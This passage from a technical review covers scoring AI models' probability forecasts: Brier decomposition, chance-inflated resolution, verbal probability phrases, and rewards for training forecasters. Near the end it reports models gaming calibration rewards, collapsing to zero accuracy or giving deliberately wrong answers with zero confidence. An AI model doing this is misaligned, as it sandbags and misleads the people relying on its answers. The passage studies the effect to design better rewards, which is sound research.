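The decomposition of Opus's score gives a rough estimate of how much resolution is lost by sorting forecasts into categories. If its forecasts were perfectly recalibrated, their variance would equal the resolution of 0.034. If they also had a bell-shaped distribution, the best division into two categories would lose 36% of the resolution, or 0.012, and the best division into three would lose 19%, or 0.006. Seven categories of equal width would lose about 5%, or 0.0017.

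Using two labels would thus worsen Opus's score about as much as its calibration error does, and using seven would worsen it very little. For a model without access to news, the choice of words matters much less than what the model does not know. But the loss from using only two or three categories grows with resolution. A forecaster with a resolution of 0.10 would lose about 0.036 with two labels. As with the superforecasters, better forecasts lose more from coarse language, so AI systems that match the best people have more to lose than Opus did on Polymarket.

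These estimates assume that the model chooses words for higher likelihood as its probability rises, and that it divides the scale sensibly. The studies of confidence in answers give reason to doubt this, so the actual loss could be considerably larger.

### Resolution that comes from chance

Chance makes measured resolution too high, so the loss is hard to measure directly. In the simulation for *Foresight Arena*, one agent that picked its probabilities at random had a true resolution of zero but a measured resolution of 0.0091.

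The reason is that observed frequencies fluctuate. If a category contains n questions with a chance of q, the observed frequency varies around q with a variance of q(1 − q)/n. On average, this variance is added to the squared distance between the frequency and the base rate. The category's weight is its share of all N questions, n/N, so its contribution is q(1 − q)/N, whatever its size. Each additional category adds another contribution of this kind. The observed base rate moves with the same outcomes, which cancels about one of them. With K categories, the expected excess is therefore roughly

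(K − 1) × v / N,

where v is the average of q(1 − q) over the categories. For the random agent, with ten bins, 350 forecasts and v = 0.25, the formula gives 0.0064. The measured 0.0091 is a little above that, as can easily happen by luck.

The table shows the expected excess for v = 0.15, the value in the example with chances of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%.

| Questions | 7 categories | 20 categories | 100 categories |
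|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| 1,500 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Suppose an evaluator uses 500 questions to compare a model's percentages with a scale of seven words. If the percentages take 100 different values, they will show about 0.028 more resolution than the words even if the extra digits are random. Merging evenly spread chances into seven categories actually loses only 0.0017 of resolution, so the spurious advantage of percentages would be about sixteen times the real one.

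Chance raises measured resolution and measured calibration error by nearly the same amount, so the Brier score is almost unaffected. A model scored with too many categories will therefore look worse calibrated and better informed than it is. Li and colleagues do not state how many bins they used, which affects how much of Opus's resolution of 0.034 could be due to chance. With 1,500 questions, chance would account for only about 0.001 of it if there were ten bins, but about a third of it if there were 100.

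Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, estimate the excess from the data and subtract it. If nₖ is the number of questions in category k, and qₖ and b are the observed frequency and base rate, then

corrected resolution = measured resolution − (1/N) Σ nₖqₖ(1 − qₖ)/(nₖ − 1) + b(1 − b)/(N − 1).

The sum removes the fluctuation in the category frequencies, and the last term adds back the part that the base rate had already cancelled. For the random agent, the correction would be about 0.006, leaving a resolution of roughly 0.003. The corrected value can be slightly negative when the true resolution is close to zero. The formula also fails for a category with a single question, because the fluctuation can't be estimated from one outcome. An evaluator who lets models choose their own phrases would have to group the rare phrases first.

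Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, avoid choosing bins. They sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and require that the corrected probabilities never decrease. If events forecast at 62% happened less often than events forecast at 61%, the method merges the two values and uses their joint frequency. It repeats this until no reversals remain, then computes the decomposition from the merged groups.

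This merging removes most accidental ups and downs. For 100 equally common values that contain no information, it would leave only about five groups on average. With 500 questions and a base rate of 50%, spurious resolution would drop from about 0.05 to 0.002. But the method, like AUROC, depends on the order of the forecasts, so somebody must rank the words before applying it to verbal forecasts.

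### Paired comparisons

Usually the evaluator wants to know whether one set of forecasts is better than another, and then it helps greatly to compare them question by question. A surprising election result hurts everybody who thought it unlikely, so much of the luck cancels when the two scores are subtracted. In *Foresight Arena*, the variance of the difference between two Brier scores on a question with chance q is worked out as

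4q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts. When they are close together, there is little noise in the difference, though also little difference to find.

According to the paper's calculations, about 350 questions give an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 for an agent that disagrees with the market by 15 points on questions with even chances. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 requires about 1,400 questions, and detecting one of 0.005 requires about 5,600.

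The same reasoning gives the number of questions needed to test verbal forecasts. Suppose a forecaster knows the true chances, which are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and we compare the exact forecasts with rounded ones. Detecting the loss from rounding would take about 180 questions with two equal categories, 430 with three, and 2,400 with seven. A 500-question test could therefore detect the loss from a model that uses only "likely" and "unlikely", but would probably miss the loss from a good seven-word scale.

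These figures assume independent questions, but many forecasting questions are related. Yang and colleagues, for instance, have 72,136 bets but only 1,367 events, because one event may include a bet on each possible winner. An evaluator who treats all the bets as independent will be far too confident in the result. Treating the event as the unit is safer, much as Friedman and colleagues did with their questions.

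Results for single subjects need careful interpretation. On 34 geopolitical questions in the study by Li and colleagues, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, although the two versions were only 0.009 apart overall. A handful of confident mistakes can produce such a gap when there are so few questions.

A paired difference in Brier scores still combines calibration and resolution. To isolate resolution, an evaluator can replace each number or word with how often the events given that forecast occurred in a separate set of questions, then compare the scores. If a value is rarely used, its observed frequency is unreliable, so having many values slightly worsens the score instead of improving it. If numbers still score better after this correction, that is good evidence that their finer distinctions contain information.

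### What evaluations should report

A leaderboard that gives only Brier scores could become much more informative with little work, because its organisers already have all the forecasts and outcomes that the decomposition requires. They could publish the question set's uncertainty, the calibration error and the resolution, correct the latter two for chance, and state how they formed the categories. For systems that see market prices, they should also give the market's resolution, since otherwise readers can't tell how much of a system's resolution is its own.

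Counting how often a model uses each probability would show whether it relies on a few values. Together with resolution, those counts would help to distinguish a model that lacks information from one that expresses its information too coarsely. If the organisers released the individual forecasts, other researchers could round them to match any vocabulary of probability words and measure the resulting loss without rerunning the models.

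Rounding would not show how a model behaves when it has to answer in words from the start. To test that, evaluators would have to ask the same model the same questions in two separate conversations, with the same news available, and request a percentage in one and a phrase in the other. The sample sizes above suggest at least several hundred questions for a coarse vocabulary and a few thousand for a fine one. Ye and colleagues can replay 1,568 past events at several dates each, so an experiment of this size would no longer have to wait for the outcomes of new events, although repeated forecasts of one event would add much less information than forecasts of different events.

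## Putting numbers on words so that verbal forecasts can be scored

An evaluator can compute the resolution of verbal forecasts from the words and the outcomes, without assigning numbers to the words. This is true for other scores besides the Brier score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score (one that only an honest forecast optimises) splits into uncertainty, resolution and calibration error. In the general formula given in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022), the stated number affects only the calibration error.

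Calculating the Brier score requires a number for each word. Suppose a model calls 100 events "likely", of which 75 happen, and another 100 "doubtful", of which 15 happen. If "likely" stands for 75% and "doubtful" for 15%, the model's Brier score is 0.158. If the words stand for 65% and 25%, the score is 0.168. The resolution is 0.09 in both cases. Researchers have taken these numbers from fixed tables, from people or models that read the forecasts, and from the outcomes.

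### Fixed tables

A fixed table can come from surveys of what people mean by a word or from an official scale, and the two sometimes disagree. In the table that Duan and colleagues compiled from psychological studies, "unlikely" stands for 19.8%. On the official American intelligence scale it covers 20% to 45%, with a midpoint of 32.5%. If the events a model calls "unlikely" happen 20% of the time, scoring the word at the official midpoint adds 0.016 to the average penalty on them. The choice hardly matters for "likely", because the survey value is 65.5% and the official midpoint is 67.5%. The official value makes sense if the prompt gave the model that scale. If the model chose its words freely, the survey value is closer to what an ordinary reader will understand.

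Survey tables can also rank phrases in an odd order. Duan and colleagues combined direct percentage estimates, midpoints of ranges, and ratings on a seven-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. As a result, "certain" (96.2%) ranks above "absolutely certain" (92%), presumably because different people rated the two phrases in different studies.

Still, a fixed table has the advantage that the evaluator chooses it before seeing any outcomes. The evaluator therefore can't fit it to the results to favor a particular model, and can show it to the forecaster in advance.

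### Asking readers what a forecast means

In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) wanted to score forecasts as analysts publish them, such as a statement that an Iranian cleric had "a fair chance" of joining the Assembly of Experts. They extracted 237 predicted events from 14 documents, including two US National Intelligence Estimates, and asked readers what probability the text implied, regardless of their own opinion. The three main readers agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, but one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%.

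The events were often as vague as the probabilities. One document, for example, predicted that Iran would end up "backing down" over its nuclear programme. Other people who had not seen the documents therefore judged whether each event had happened. When two of them gave a verdict on the same event, they agreed 79% of the time. Their verdicts settled the outcomes of 187 events.

The readings were well calibrated, with an error of 0.018. Lehner and colleagues also report a "discrimination index" of 0.066. Their printed formula uses the readings where resolution would use the observed frequencies, so it measures how spread out the readings were. Their published counts imply a resolution of about 0.059, a quarter of the maximum, and 0.009 of that is probably due to chance.

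Lehner and colleagues consider such figures uninformative, because analysts write about hard questions and mostly mention events they expect to happen. In their data, 61% of the readings lay between 70% and 90%. Their objection is a good reason not to compare the documents with forecasters who answered different questions, but it is much weaker when both answer the same questions.

Stastny and Lehner (2018) used this design in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They took 99 questions from 41 American intelligence reports and posted them on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. For each question, one to four experienced analysts read the report and inferred a probability. The calibration errors in the table are as published, and the other figures are calculated from the counts in five bins.

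| | Reports, as read | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.097 | 0.047 |
| Resolution | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| Uncertainty | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Brier score | 0.223 | 0.143 |

The reports did worse than always forecasting the base rate, which would score 0.149. Miscalibration accounted for most of their gap with the market, since readers inferred probabilities that were much too high. But if both were perfectly recalibrated, the market would still be ahead by about 0.03. The market had the benefit of later news, although its lead was smaller when more time had passed between a report and the posting of its question.

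It is less clear that the reports' wording caused the low resolution. Of the 83 questions with at least two readers, 22 had readings that differed by 50 points or more. Such noise puts questions in the wrong bins and lowers the measured resolution, even if the reports were carefully worded. Readers' own opinions also affected the result. Readings that differed from the average for their question did so in the same direction as the reader's personal forecast 129 times and in the opposite direction 82 times. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes that the study shows the market to be more accurate than the reports, and notes that the readers had stated their own forecasts before interpreting the text.

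### Readings as a spread

Averaging the readings hides the disagreement. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, instead keep the whole spread. They describe the readings of a sentence with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that has an average and a concentration, which is higher when readers agree more. The expected Brier score of a randomly chosen reader is then

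variance of the readings + (average reading − outcome)².

Suppose one reader takes a report to mean 25% and another takes it to mean 75%. Each is 25 points from the average, so the variance is 0.0625. Whether or not the event occurs, the two readers' scores will average 0.0625 worse than that of a reader who took the report to mean 50%. This difference comes from the report's ambiguity, and a shared definition of the words would remove it.

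Yeh and colleagues use the spreads to rewrite a model's answers to factual questions in four steps:

1. They estimate the confidence of the original answer from its wording, from its token probabilities, or from how far 20 answers to the same question agree.
2. They correct the average confidence with a curve fitted to 30% of the questions.
3. They look up the five hedging expressions whose spreads are closest to the corrected one.
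4. Another language model rewrites the answer with those expressions as a guide.

To build the list of expressions, they put each hedge into sentences that nobody could check, such as "It rains tomorrow", and collected up to 180 ratings of each hedge from three small language models. On an existing set of hedged statements, the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of human readers. That is good enough for ordering phrases, but the variance term also depends on the models disagreeing about a phrase as much as people do, which the correlation does not establish.

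On three sets of questions, the rewriting reduced a version of expected calibration error by 38–43% when it used the original wording as the signal, and by 45–59% when it used the agreement among 20 answers. Yeh and colleagues do not report resolution. Recalibration based on the original wording could hardly have added any. Agreement among answers is new information, so words rewritten using it may well separate right answers from wrong ones better than the originals did, but calibration error does not measure this.

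Yeh and colleagues also propose a measure, faithfulness divergence. It treats the spread of readings as a prior belief, updates it with the outcome, and multiplies the size of the change by the concentration. They warn that it is not a proper scoring rule. When readers agree closely, the measure is roughly (1 − m)/(2m) for a right answer and m/(2(1 − m)) for a wrong one, where m is the average reading. A model that is 90% sure then gets its best expected result by sounding 75% sure. The measure also penalises ambiguous wording lightly. In one comparison, right answers that readers consistently took as about 45% confident got a worse value (0.550) than wrong answers with an average reading of 66% but little agreement (0.486).

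### Values fitted to outcomes

VOCAL, the method that Duan and colleagues propose, takes the numbers from the outcomes. The outcomes here are right and wrong answers, not future events. A model answers a question using hedging phrases and lists the phrases it used. Each phrase has an adjustable value between 0 and 1, and the confidence of an answer, c, is the average of the values of its phrases. VOCAL looks for the values that minimise the average penalty over all answers, where the penalty is

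−ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

This is the logarithmic score. If every answer contained exactly one phrase, the best value for a phrase would be the share of answers containing it that were right. A phrase used in 80 answers, 60 of them right, would get 75%. When answers contain several phrases, the best value for each also depends on the phrases that appear with it.

Rare phrases provide too little data for this, so VOCAL adds a second penalty that pulls similar phrases together:

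γ Σ Wᵢⱼ(cᵢ − cⱼ)².

Here cᵢ and cⱼ are the values of two phrases, Wᵢⱼ is their similarity, and γ, set to 0.005, is the strength of the pull. Similarity is the share of three-character sequences that the phrases have in common. (Duan and colleagues write only "3-gram", which is read here as three characters because a single word contains no sequence of three words.) Shared characters are a crude guide to meaning. "Likely" shares four of six sequences with "unlikely" but only four of nine with "very likely", and none with "probable". The smoothing therefore pulls "likely" more strongly towards its opposite than towards "very likely" or its synonym "probable".

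Duan and colleagues fitted the values on 300 questions from each of six sets and tested them on 1,000 others. The human table already gave an AUROC clearly above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where VOCAL raised the AUROC from 0.41 to about 0.6. An AUROC below 0.5 means that phrases people consider more confident went with wrong answers more often than with right ones, so new values could help by reversing the order. For answers with a single phrase, new values can improve AUROC only by changing the order of the phrases, and resolution stays the same.

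In five of six comparisons, VOCAL beat two measures based on the token probabilities of a single answer. On difficult arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3.1's phrases reached an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.520 and 0.567 for the token-probability measures. On trivia, GPT-4o's phrases reached only 0.573, slightly below the better token-probability measure at 0.575. Methods that compare five sampled answers did about as well as VOCAL overall and often better on trivia, but they need several times as much computation.

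The good calibration results depend on a further correction by isotonic regression, which reduced GPT-4o's average ECE on three question sets from 0.131 to 0.028, the lowest of seven methods. Values fitted to outcomes should need little correction if they carry over to new questions. However, Duan and colleagues had stretched every method's scores to fill the whole scale before first measuring ECE, which may explain much of the error before correction.

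### Private codes and rare words

Some of the fitted values look absurd. For GPT-4o on science questions, "likely" was 0%, "very likely" was 35.5% and "pretty sure" was 100%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, "likely" was 99.7% and "highly likely" was 0.8%.

A model may use words consistently but with meanings that readers cannot know without seeing the outcomes. Suppose a model uses "likely" and "unlikely" equally often, but events it calls "likely" happen 10% of the time and events it calls "unlikely" happen 90% of the time. Its resolution is 0.16, and if each word is assigned its observed frequency, the Brier score is an excellent 0.09. A reader who takes the words to mean 70% and 20% would score 0.515, about twice as bad as the 0.25 from ignoring the model and always assuming 50%.

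Subtler codes would be harder to notice. A model could use "likely" for 70% and "probable" for 90%, and people would miss the distinction because they treat the two words as synonyms. Scores based on fitted values don't penalize this, because they depend only on how well the model's words sort the questions. An evaluator should therefore score the same forecasts twice, once with fitted values and once with the values people give the words. The gap between the two scores measures how much worse the forecasts are for a reader who misunderstands the model's words.

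The strange values for GPT-4o are more likely to be noise than a private code. Eight of its phrases, including "very likely", "because" and "typically", have exactly the same value, 0.355. Eight separately measured frequencies are unlikely to be identical, so these values probably reflect the fitting procedure and a handful of examples. Values learned from one model's answers to science questions also worked for other models, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72, and they would not carry over so well if each model had a private code.

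Suppose answers with a certain phrase are right with probability q. Setting the phrase's value to the frequency observed in n examples adds the variance of that frequency, q(1 − q)/n, to the Brier score on new questions. For q = 70%, this adds 0.21 after one example, 0.021 after ten and 0.002 after a hundred. Using a human norm that is 15 points off adds 0.0225, so the fitted value is better after about ten examples. If the norm is only five points off, the fitted value needs 84 examples to match it.

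The error instead makes rare phrases look better on the data used for fitting, so evaluators have to report the score on separate questions. They could also start from the human norm for each phrase and let the data move it gradually, for instance by counting the norm as ten observations. A phrase with a norm of 70% and one right answer would then stand for 73% instead of 100%. In Duan and colleagues' test, increasing the training data from 100 to 500 examples raised AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60.

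### What a limited menu rewards

Once a forecaster knows which number each word stands for, the scoring rule determines when it should switch from one word to the next. Suppose the only suitable words stand for 20% and 50%. Under the Brier score, the forecaster should choose the word whose number is closer to its own probability estimate, so it should switch at 35%.

The logarithmic score charges −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Moving from 20% to 50% saves ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 when the event happens and costs ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 when it does not. The two balance when

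0.916q = 0.470(1 − q),

which gives q = 33.9%. The difference from 35% is small here but grows near the ends of the scale. Between words worth 2% and 20%, the Brier score puts the switch at 11% and the logarithmic score at 8.1%. Two honest forecasters with the same beliefs and the same menu could therefore choose different words because different scores apply to them.

Scoring a word by a single value can be a problem when the word also has an official range. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, prove that scoring each range at its midpoint with the Brier score is proper only if all ranges are equally wide. The ranges on the official American scale differ in width, and Friedman and colleagues also scored them at their midpoints.

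| Neighbouring terms | Official boundary | Best switching point |
|---|---|---|
| remote / very unlikely | 5% | 7.5% |
| very unlikely / unlikely | 20% | 22.5% |
| unlikely / even chance | 45% | 41.25% |

The upper half of the scale mirrors the lower. An analyst who believes the chance is 43% should officially write "unlikely" but would expect a better score for "even chance".

Mitchell and Ferro provide a simple correction. For a range from a to b, the penalty is (1 − a)(1 − b) if the event happens and ab if it does not. "Likely", which covers 55% to 80%, has a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.44 if it does not. For "very likely", which covers 80% to 95%, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.76. At a chance of 80%, both terms have an expected penalty of 0.16, so the term with the lower expected penalty changes at the official boundary. The corrected scores can't be compared directly with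 ordinary Brier scores, because the correction reduces the penalty more for wide ranges than for narrow ones.

To see how much this matters, Mitchell and Ferro took computed rain forecasts from the British and Australian weather services and worked out which range a forecaster would issue to get the best midpoint score. That range would usually have been wrong on no more than about 15% of occasions, and the measured skill barely changed. The main harm is that a reader who trusts the official definitions of the words gets a misleading range.

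All this assumes that the forecaster has an exact probability in mind and only the vocabulary is coarse. If the belief is a range, such as "somewhere between 20% and 50%", no such correction exists. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that a scoring rule that never penalises honest reports of such beliefs must give every forecast the same score.

### When a small loss in score is a large loss to the user

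How much a fine distinction is worth also depends on the choice of score. Suppose a forecaster uses "very unlikely" for two equally large groups of events, one with a 1% chance and the other with a 19% chance, and readers take the phrase to mean 10%, the correct average. Each group lies nine percentage points from that average, so merging them adds only 0.0081 to the Brier score.

Suppose a user can pay 5 to avoid a loss of 100, so protection is worth buying when the chance of the loss exceeds 5%. If the forecasts distinguish the two groups, the user pays 5 for each event in the 19% group and accepts an expected loss of 1 for each event in the 1% group, an average of 3. If the merged word makes every forecast 10%, the user always buys protection and pays 5, which is two thirds more.

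The Brier score makes the loss from merging 1% and 19% look small because it averages over many kinds of user. A formula in Mitchell and Ferro's paper, which goes back to Schervish, builds every proper score from decisions at different thresholds. If users can pay t to avoid a loss of 1, and their thresholds t are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Brier score is exactly twice the average amount by which their costs exceed those of somebody who knew the outcomes. Merging the two forecasts harms only users with thresholds between 1% and 19%, and the other 82% would make the same decision either way.

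The logarithmic score uses the same construction but gives each threshold a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 21 at 5% and 4 at 50%. Merging groups with chances of 41% and 59% worsens the Brier score by 0.0081, and so does merging groups with chances of 1% and 19%. The logarithmic score worsens by 0.016 in the first case and 0.054 in the second. An evaluator who cares about rare disasters therefore has reason to prefer the logarithmic score, or to score the intended users' decisions directly.

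The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if "impossible" stands for exactly 0% and the event happens even once. GPT-4o's fitted value for "likely", 0.000 to three decimal places, would bring a penalty nearly as severe the first time an answer containing only that word was right. The evaluator therefore has to keep every word's value away from 0% and 100%, and the choice of limit can change which of two models scores better.

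## Rewarding numerical forecasts in training with five scoring rules

A score for evaluating forecasts can also be used to train a model to make them. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is a proper score of the model's numerical forecast, it depends on both calibration and resolution, so the model can get a higher reward by improving either.

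On the four groups of questions with chances of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, a model that states 50% every time is already calibrated. If it learns to state the four exact chances, its average Brier reward (the Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better) rises from −0.25 to −0.15, and its average logarithmic reward rises from −0.69 to −0.47. A reward based on ECE alone would be at its maximum from the start, so training would leave the model stating the base rate every time.

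Under any proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, so in theory a developer could use any such rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the choice matters in practice.

### Five rewards with the same best answer

Turtel and colleagues built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of the 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026, and the model could use only news published by 15 January. They kept 965 questions for testing, of which 28.5% settled as "yes", and used the other 7,076 for training. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for 200 steps each, varying only the reward between copies.

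Three of the rewards have simple formulas. If r is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, they are

- logarithmic: ln r
- Brier: −(1 − r)²
- spherical: r / √(r² + (1 − r)²).

The other two come from Schervish's construction and differ in how they weight the decision thresholds. The penalty for a forecast p is the integral of (1 − t)w(t) from p to 1 if the event happens, and the integral of t·w(t) from 0 to p if it does not. The weight w(t) sets how much each threshold t counts, and for a reward called Beta(α,β) it is proportional to tᵅ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵝ⁻¹. Beta(1,1) weights all thresholds equally and gives half the Brier score. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) concentrates the weight around 50%.

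The reward for the same fine distinction therefore varies greatly between scoring rules. Suppose a model gives one number to two groups of events and then learns to tell them apart. The table shows the gain in reward from separating chances of 1% and 19%, divided by the gain from separating chances of 41% and 59%.

| Reward | Gain at 1% and 19%, relative to 41% and 59% |
|---|---|
| Beta(2,8) | 11 |
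| Logarithmic | 3.3 |
| Brier | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.5 |
| Beta(8,8) | less than 0.01 |

With unlimited training, these differences would disappear, because the exact chances score highest under every rule. After only 200 steps, a model might have learned mainly the distinctions that its scoring rule rewards strongly.

### How training compares forecasts

Turtel and colleagues used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. For each question, the model writes eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a forecast. The method calculates each forecast's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the forecast's own reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a forecast only needs a higher reward than its group's average to be reinforced.

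Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening and a group contains two forecasts, 20% and 40%. If the event happens, their Brier rewards are −0.64 and −0.36, so the advantage of 40% is +0.14. If it does not happen, the rewards are −0.04 and −0.16, and the advantage of 40% is −0.06. Since 0.3 × 0.14 equals 0.7 × 0.06, these advantages cancel on average, and both forecasts have an expected reward of −0.22. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected rewards are −0.639 for 20% and −0.632 for 40%, so training would slowly favour 40%. Beta(2,8) also favours 40%, while the spherical rule and Beta(8,8) favour 20%. All five rules would favour 30% if the model had also written that forecast.

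Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can stop a proper score from rewarding honest forecasts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two forecasts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, not its size. If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecast of 20% beats an honest 30% whenever the event does not happen, which is 70% of the time. A forecast of 0% would win just as often, so training would push the model towards false certainty.

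*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives this bias towards overconfidence mathematically and reports that models trained without the division stayed calibrated. Turtel and colleagues left the division out.

### What the five models learned

Each model forecast every test question five times. The table pools those forecasts, except that AUROC is the average of five separate values.

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
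|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Untrained | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

All five rewards improved every measure. The Brier-trained model had the highest AUROC, and the log-trained model had the lowest ECE. Their Brier scores differed by 0.0005.

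Turtel and colleagues do not publish Murphy's decomposition, but the table allows a rough estimate. With a base rate of 28.5%, uncertainty is 0.204. If the square of the ECE stands in for the calibration error, as with the Kalshi forecasts, resolution is about 0.030 for the untrained model and between 0.038 and 0.042 for the five trained ones. Uneven gaps across the bins would raise these figures by different amounts. On this estimate, training improved resolution by roughly a third with every reward, and Beta(8,8) scored worse than the others because of its calibration. Its gain in resolution is surprising, since this reward gives a model almost no extra reward for telling a 1% chance from a 19% one, and most of the test events did not happen.

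Taking the median of several forecasts gives some of the improvement without training. The median of five forecasts from the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.742, about the same as a single forecast from the log-trained model. But its ECE was still 0.107, so taking the median improved the ranking without fixing the calibration.

When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic training with three random seeds each, the Brier-trained model's lead in AUROC disappeared. Both sets of models averaged 0.7395, and the Brier-trained models ranged from 0.733 to 0.752. The log-trained models still had a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), although the worst of them had a higher ECE than the best Brier-trained model. The other three rewards have only one run each, so their small differences in AUROC could easily be due to chance.

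Average response length also differed, from 363 tokens after spherical training to 1,089 after Brier training and 2,692 after Beta(8,8) training, so the rewards were not compared at equal amounts of computation. Turtel and colleagues studied one base model with one set of training settings, which they did not tune for each reward. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training and whose software produced the questions. The improvement over the untrained model is well supported, but the evidence for preferring one reward over another is much weaker. For the Brier-trained model, the 99% confidence interval for the reduction in Brier score relative to the untrained model runs from 0.009 to 0.035.

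### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also split the improvement into changes in bias, information and noise. They used a statistical model that Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed in *Bias, Information, Noise* with data from the forecasting tournaments that US intelligence sponsored. Bias is a general tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the variation unrelated to them.

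Bias corresponds fairly closely to calibration, and information to resolution, but noise damages both calibration and resolution. Suppose half of a set of events have a 20% chance and half have a 40% chance. A forecaster who states these chances has a resolution of 0.01. If a constant bias raises every forecast by ten percentage points, the calibration error becomes 0.01 and the resolution is unchanged.

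Suppose instead that the forecaster randomly moves each forecast up or down by ten points. Events with a 20% chance get 10% or 30%, and events with a 40% chance get 30% or 50%. The 30% category contains equal numbers of both kinds, so readers can no longer tell them apart. Resolution falls to 0.005, and the forecasts of 10% and 50% are too extreme, which creates a calibration error of 0.005. The Brier score worsens by 0.01, half from the lost resolution and half from the calibration error. Averaging many such forecasts of the same event would remove these random errors, but not a bias that all the forecasts share.

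The next table shows how much each component reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the untrained model's score. Negative numbers mean the component got worse.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

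Correcting bias contributed the most under four of the five rewards and tied with information under Beta(8,8). The untrained model stated low probabilities too rarely, given that most answers were "no", and training with each of the five rewards corrected much of this.

The contrast between the Brier and logarithmic rewards reappeared in the repeated runs. The Brier-trained models had more information, worth 2.5% of the score, but the log-trained ones had less noise, worth 2.3%, and less bias, worth 1.2%. This could explain why their average AUROC was identical, since extra noise can offset extra information in rankings of single forecasts. If so, averaging should help the Brier-trained model more, and in the main experiment it did. Taking the median of five forecasts raised its AUROC from 0.751 to 0.771, while the log-trained model's rose from 0.741 to 0.752. That comparison comes from one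 run of each, and the estimates of information, noise and bias assume normally distributed signals.

### When the model chooses the answer

Rewards for confidence in answers need an extra term, because a model can control whether its answer is right. If it answers every question wrongly, the uncertainty term of its Brier score is zero, and stating a confidence of 0% each time makes the whole score perfect.

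This happens in practice. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the Brier reward alone, and its accuracy fell to zero. Their remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds one point for a right answer:

reward = 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one,

where c is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then

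p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² grows with p, the model gets the highest expected reward by giving its best answer and stating its confidence honestly. Without the extra point, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong.

If the penalty is too large relative to the reward for a right answer, a model can do better on hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Suppose the model states its true probability p of being right. If the Brier penalty counts double, its expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%, while the deliberately wrong answer scores zero. With the logarithmic penalty and one point for a right answer, the deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever p is below about 65%.

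Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed the effect in a model with 3 billion parameters. On one set of questions, training with the logarithmic penalty lowered the model's accuracy on the hardest third from 21% to 2%. The double Brier penalty lowered it to 10%, while the RLCR reward left it at 20%. The effect does not always appear. Damani and colleagues trained their larger model with the logarithmic penalty on similar questions, and it still answered 59.5% correctly.

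### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had good reason to be more confident on some questions than on others. The table shows results on new HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present.

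| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
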